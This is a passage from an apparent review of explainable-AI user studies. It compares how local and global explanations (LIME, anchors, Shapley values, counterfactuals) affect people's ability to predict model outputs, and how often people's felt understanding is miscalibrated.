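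A narrow explanation may also be more accurate where it applies. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that depth and accuracy can conflict, citing the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. She argues that a law fitted directly to measurements, such as one for the decay rate of a radioactive isotope, often describes a system better than one derived from a fundamental equation, because the derivation relies on approximations.

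The conflict is different for machine learning models, because the broadest account of a model's outputs, its full set of weights, gives each output exactly. Making a broad account short enough to read is what reduces its accuracy, as with the single curve for bicycle rentals on all days.

A short explanation of one refusal can be enough for an applicant who wants to understand, contest or reverse it, and rules for very different applicants would only be a distraction. But a short explanation can also leave out something the applicant would want to know. Suppose a lender refuses people with debts only if they live in certain postcodes. A refused applicant given an explanation restricted to their own postcode could learn, correctly, that clearing the debts would have secured the loan, but would not learn that people with the same debts in other postcodes were getting loans.

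## Experiments on whether local explanations help people understand a model

An explanation that covers only one postcode may be true and short, but a refused applicant could still misread it. Researchers narrow explanations so that people can understand them, and only tests on people can show whether this works. In most of the experiments below, people learned something from local explanations, but few worked out how the whole model behaved, and they judged their own understanding poorly.

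### Forward simulation

Experiments usually measure understanding by forward simulation. Participants study some inputs along with the model's outputs and explanations of those outputs, then predict the model's output for other inputs. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models, comparing feature attributions put into words with the reasons models write for their own answers.

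In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed forward simulation, in which participants would predict a model's output for an input given the explanation of that input. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this can make the task trivial. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability that nearly reveals the output. Most later experiments therefore ask about inputs whose explanations don't reveal the output.

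Asking participants about a new input tests different things depending on whether the explanation covers that input. Suppose a participant learns that the lender's model from earlier sections approves everyone with a high income and no debts. They only have to apply this rule to predict the decision for another such applicant. They should answer "I don't know" about someone with debts, because the rule implies nothing about that person. If they have to guess, they may do well without understanding anything more. Someone who assumes that the model refuses everybody else will be right about five of the six other kinds of applicant.

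If an explanation covers a share c of the test inputs, and a participant is right with probability a inside the region and b outside it, the expected score is

ca + (1 − c)b.

When an explanation applies to few cases, a participant's score depends mostly on guesses about the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors for a neural network predicting incomes applied to 7.6% of new cases on average. A participant who would otherwise be right 70% of the time gains only about two percentage points by using one such anchor to get every case it covers right.

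### Anchors and LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018, with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the outputs of a model for incomes, a model for re-arrests, and a system that answers questions about pictures. They made predictions before seeing any explanations and again after seeing either one LIME explanation or one anchor. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

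Each cell in the table gives the share of questions that students answered, followed by the share of those answers that were right.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 80%, 55% | 89%, 68% | 43%, 100% |
| Re-arrests | 64%, 83% | 55%, 98% | 25%, 98% |
| First picture | 40%, 62% | 72%, 58% | 32%, 93% |
| Second picture | 31%, 68% | 54%, 76% | 27%, 99% |

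Students with an anchor were nearly always right when they answered. They took 13 seconds per prediction about incomes, while students with a LIME explanation took 29. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give people a more precise understanding of a model.

But students with an anchor answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the two percentages in each cell gives roughly the share of all questions that students answered correctly. For incomes, this is 61% with LIME, 43% with an anchor and 44% with no explanation. The share is also higher with LIME than with anchors on the other three tasks. However, students with LIME answered about 28% of all the income questions wrongly, while students with an anchor gave no wrong answers. The anchors mainly taught students when not to answer. That is valuable if a wrong guess could do harm, but it is different from helping students predict more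 of what the model does.

The advantage of anchors over LIME was also less consistent after students saw a second explanation. Their answers about incomes were then right 87% of the time with anchors and 90% with LIME, while their answers about re-arrests were right 96% of the time with anchors and 73% with LIME.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who applied a LIME explanation to every input. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, these users were right 66% to 81% of the time. Other simulated users applied LIME only when it gave a high enough probability. They could match the precision of anchors while answering about as many questions, but the threshold they needed varied from 67% to 91%, and the researchers had to look at the test answers to find it. A limit based on distance from the explained input worked less well, so telling people to apply LIME only to similar cases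 would probably not have been enough.

### When participants have to guess

Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every question. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates about the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted incomes. Participants first made predictions without explanations, then received explanations and predicted the same cases again. The networks were right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half, so a participant who always gave the true answer would match the network's output only half the time.

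They compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a series of changes leading to a different decision, a comparison with a prototype (a typical case the network had learned), and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of simulation, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
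|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Changes leading to a different decision | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on incomes and prototypes in counterfactual simulation, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Among twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to reach that level by chance. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit from the other methods.

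The result for anchors seems to contradict the earlier study, which used the same income data and a similar network. Both results could be true if anchors mostly help people recognise which cases they cover, since this raises the score when people can decline to answer, but not when they have to guess about the other cases.

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network classified a review as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the network's answer for an altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave them no reason to expect either answer. The network switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions, across all the methods, were right.

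Memory may also have limited the gains in forward simulation. Participants couldn't look back at the 16 explained examples while predicting, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned.

### Finding the reason without predicting the output

A person may know which factor decided one of a model's outputs and still be unable to predict the next output. A Dutch experiment tested both abilities with a fictitious system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The 45 participants, who did not have diabetes, saw 18 pieces of advice with a rule, a past example, or no explanation. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and chose which of three factors had decided it.

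Participants who had seen rules identified the deciding factor more often than the other two groups. But neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since people without explanations found the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement.

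In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a study with 200 participants, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the reverse can also happen. Participants saw wavy curves, each with a heatmap marking the part that supposedly mattered to an AI. The "AI" was a fixed rule that put a curve in class A if the important part was a peak and in class B if it was a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made the rule hard to spot without help. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more.

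Each test curve came with its own heatmap, which showed only where to look, so participants had to work out the general rule themselves. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighted area so that it only partly overlapped the correct area.

| Overlap with the right area | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
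| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, and reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants stayed near chance, while others predicted very well. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

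This is strong evidence that people can see correct local explanations and still not learn a global rule, even a very simple one. It is weaker evidence about how accurate a surrogate has to be, because Baer and colleagues varied what a heatmap highlighted, not how closely a surrogate's outputs matched a model's.

### Generalising from single cases

Real models rarely follow one short rule, so generalising from single cases is riskier. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using a random forest that predicted whether borrowers would default. They showed people a table of 16 loan applications and coloured each entry according to its Shapley value. Participants could also view more applications and try out invented ones. Forty took part under supervision and 107 online.

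Participants then answered eight questions about the model. In six, they chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applications. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. So people had learned something, but not much. The experiment can't show how much they learned from the Shapley values, because nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions.

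Six of the supervised participants also thought aloud. All six noticed that features interact, but they often misjudged how much. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, overlooking the effect of gender. Some expected the risk to keep rising or falling with the number of dependants, and called the model illogical when it didn't. They treated a feature's score in one application as a general rule about that feature, which can fail when features interact.

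Six people are too few to show how common these mistakes are. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested for such mistakes more systematically, with 200 online participants. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it left open. The models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, were simple enough for the explanations to be entirely faithful, so an inaccurate surrogate could not have caused the errors.

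Participants were better at recognising which conclusions an explanation supported than which it left undetermined. Feature importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary were the easiest explanations to understand, but participants also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand but less misleading. Participants mistakenly inferred facts about the whole model from local explanations, and facts about single predictions from global ones.

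The second mistake is easy to overlook. A feature that matters a great deal on average can make no difference to one applicant, as with income in the lender's model when the applicant has debts and no guarantor. People given a global explanation instead of a local one may therefore draw a different unsupported conclusion.

### Felt understanding

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people how well they understand. This is cheap, but the answers can be badly wrong.

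Chromik and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 7 at several points. The online group averaged 4.33 after seeing the predictions alone and 4.75 after adding Shapley values. Their ratings barely changed during the test, but when they saw their results the average fell to 3.64, lower than before they had any explanation. In the end, 72% of them gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations.

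People can be expected to lower their ratings after a disappointing result. The supervised group gives better evidence of an illusion of understanding, because their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they only tried to write down how the model worked. Ratings from online participants, who spent less time writing, did not fall significantly at that stage. Psychologists have found that people also feel they understand bicycles and tides until they have to explain them.

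Other experiments also found a weak link between ratings and performance. Hase and Bansal's participants rated the combined explanations among the best, although these did not clearly improve their performance. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were of little use for predicting accuracy. In the insulin experiment, people shown rules felt they understood the system better than people shown no explanation did, but this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted the system's advice.

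Baer and colleagues found that ratings rose with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Ratings are therefore hard to rely on in practice, because users usually can't check whether an explanation is correct. Confidence can also be misleading. In the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than people who recognised that the explanation left the question open.

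Ratings are not always misleading, however. In the comparison of anchors and LIME, 24 of the 26 students said they would be more precise with anchors, which mostly agrees with the results. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

### Following advice and making good decisions

Understanding a model, trusting it and making good decisions with it are also separate matters. A second insulin experiment, with another 45 people, used a system whose advice was wrong a third of the time. Participants received feedback during practice, so they could learn when to ignore the advice. Those who saw explanations followed the advice more often than those who didn't, even when it was wrong, and did not make significantly more correct decisions.

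An explanation can thus persuade people without helping them. Someone who understood where the system failed would follow it less often in those cases, but in an experiment that measured only trust, increased agreement with the system would count as a success.

### Local and global explanations compared directly

Few experiments give some people local explanations and others global ones. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) did so in *Explaining Models* with 160 online workers, but asked them to judge whether a model's predictions were fair rather than to predict its outputs. The model was a logistic regression that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each worker saw six defendants with one style of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly.

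One global style showed the model's weight for each feature as a row of plus or minus signs, and the other gave the share of past defendants in each category of the training data who had the predicted outcome. One local style listed the changes that would have reversed the prediction, and the other reported what had happened to similar defendants.

Some workers saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and others saw predictions from a model trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. For two of the six defendants, changing race alone could reverse the first model's prediction. Workers rated the predictions for these defendants as less fair, and the gap was larger with local explanation styles than with global ones. The difference was clearest between the local list of reversing changes and the global feature weights (p = 0.02). Two of the other comparisons between local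 and global styles differed in the same direction, but not significantly (p = 0.07 for each).

It makes sense that a local explanation would reveal this problem better, because it shows directly whether race decided a particular case. A reader could calculate this from exact weights, but few people would, and rows of plus signs are too coarse for the calculation. The local explanation doesn't show how common the problem is, though. Race could decide the outcome in only about 2% of the test cases, but workers saw two such cases among the six because the researchers had deliberately overrepresented them.

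People's existing beliefs also affected how fair they found the predictions. Listing the changes that would reverse a prediction made it seem less fair only to people who thought that using race was unfair. Global explanations raised the fairness ratings of people who already trusted machine learning. This finding is about trust, since Dodge and colleagues did not test whether those people understood the model better.

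A global explanation can also be hard to use. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people global surrogates of neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. Each person saw a linear model's weights, a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms. People using a tree predicted less accurately from memory than when they could read it, but those using weights showed no such drop. Participants also found it harder to choose a change that would alter the output than to predict it.

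Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose global explanations because people tend to apply the same rules broadly instead of forming a new rule for each case. If that is true, we should expect the mistaken generalisations in Chromik and colleagues' experiment. But we can't learn whether weights or trees would have helped more than local explanations by comparing them only with each other, and fairness ratings don't show which style of explanation makes a model easier to predict.

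### Showing where an explanation applies

People may overgeneralise because nobody tells them which inputs an explanation applies to. LIME and Shapley values come without a condition that specifies those inputs. An anchor is such a condition, and students who saw anchors usually declined to answer when no anchor applied.

This is good evidence that it helps to show people where an explanation applies, but anchors also differ from LIME in other ways. Checking whether a review contains two words is easier than adding up weights, so the students might have made fewer mistakes with anchors even if LIME had also shown where its explanations applied. Hase and Bansal's results also suggest that showing where an explanation applies doesn't help people much with cases outside that range.

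Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a more direct remedy in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people about a neural network that assessed applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw Shapley values, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the output for one applicant changed with one feature. They mostly read the explanations correctly, but they often made assumptions when they needed information that an explanation didn't provide. For example, some took the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

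Offering more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question, explains why, and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, for both Shapley values and the curves.

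The chatbot combined a warning with a second explanation, so we can't attribute the improvement to the warning alone. The interviews suggest that extra explanations are not enough without the warning, but nine people are too few to establish this. The warning was also about which questions an explanation answers, such as whether it shows importance or the effect of a change, and not about which inputs it covers. Someone who understood what a LIME score measures could therefore still apply it to an applicant it doesn't cover.

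To test domain conditions directly, researchers would need to give two groups of people the same LIME scores but tell only one group the region of inputs where the scores hold. Both groups would then predict the model's outputs for inputs inside and outside that region, and could answer "I don't know". If the main problem is that explanations leave out these conditions, the informed group should make fewer mistakes than the other group outside the region and do about as well inside it.
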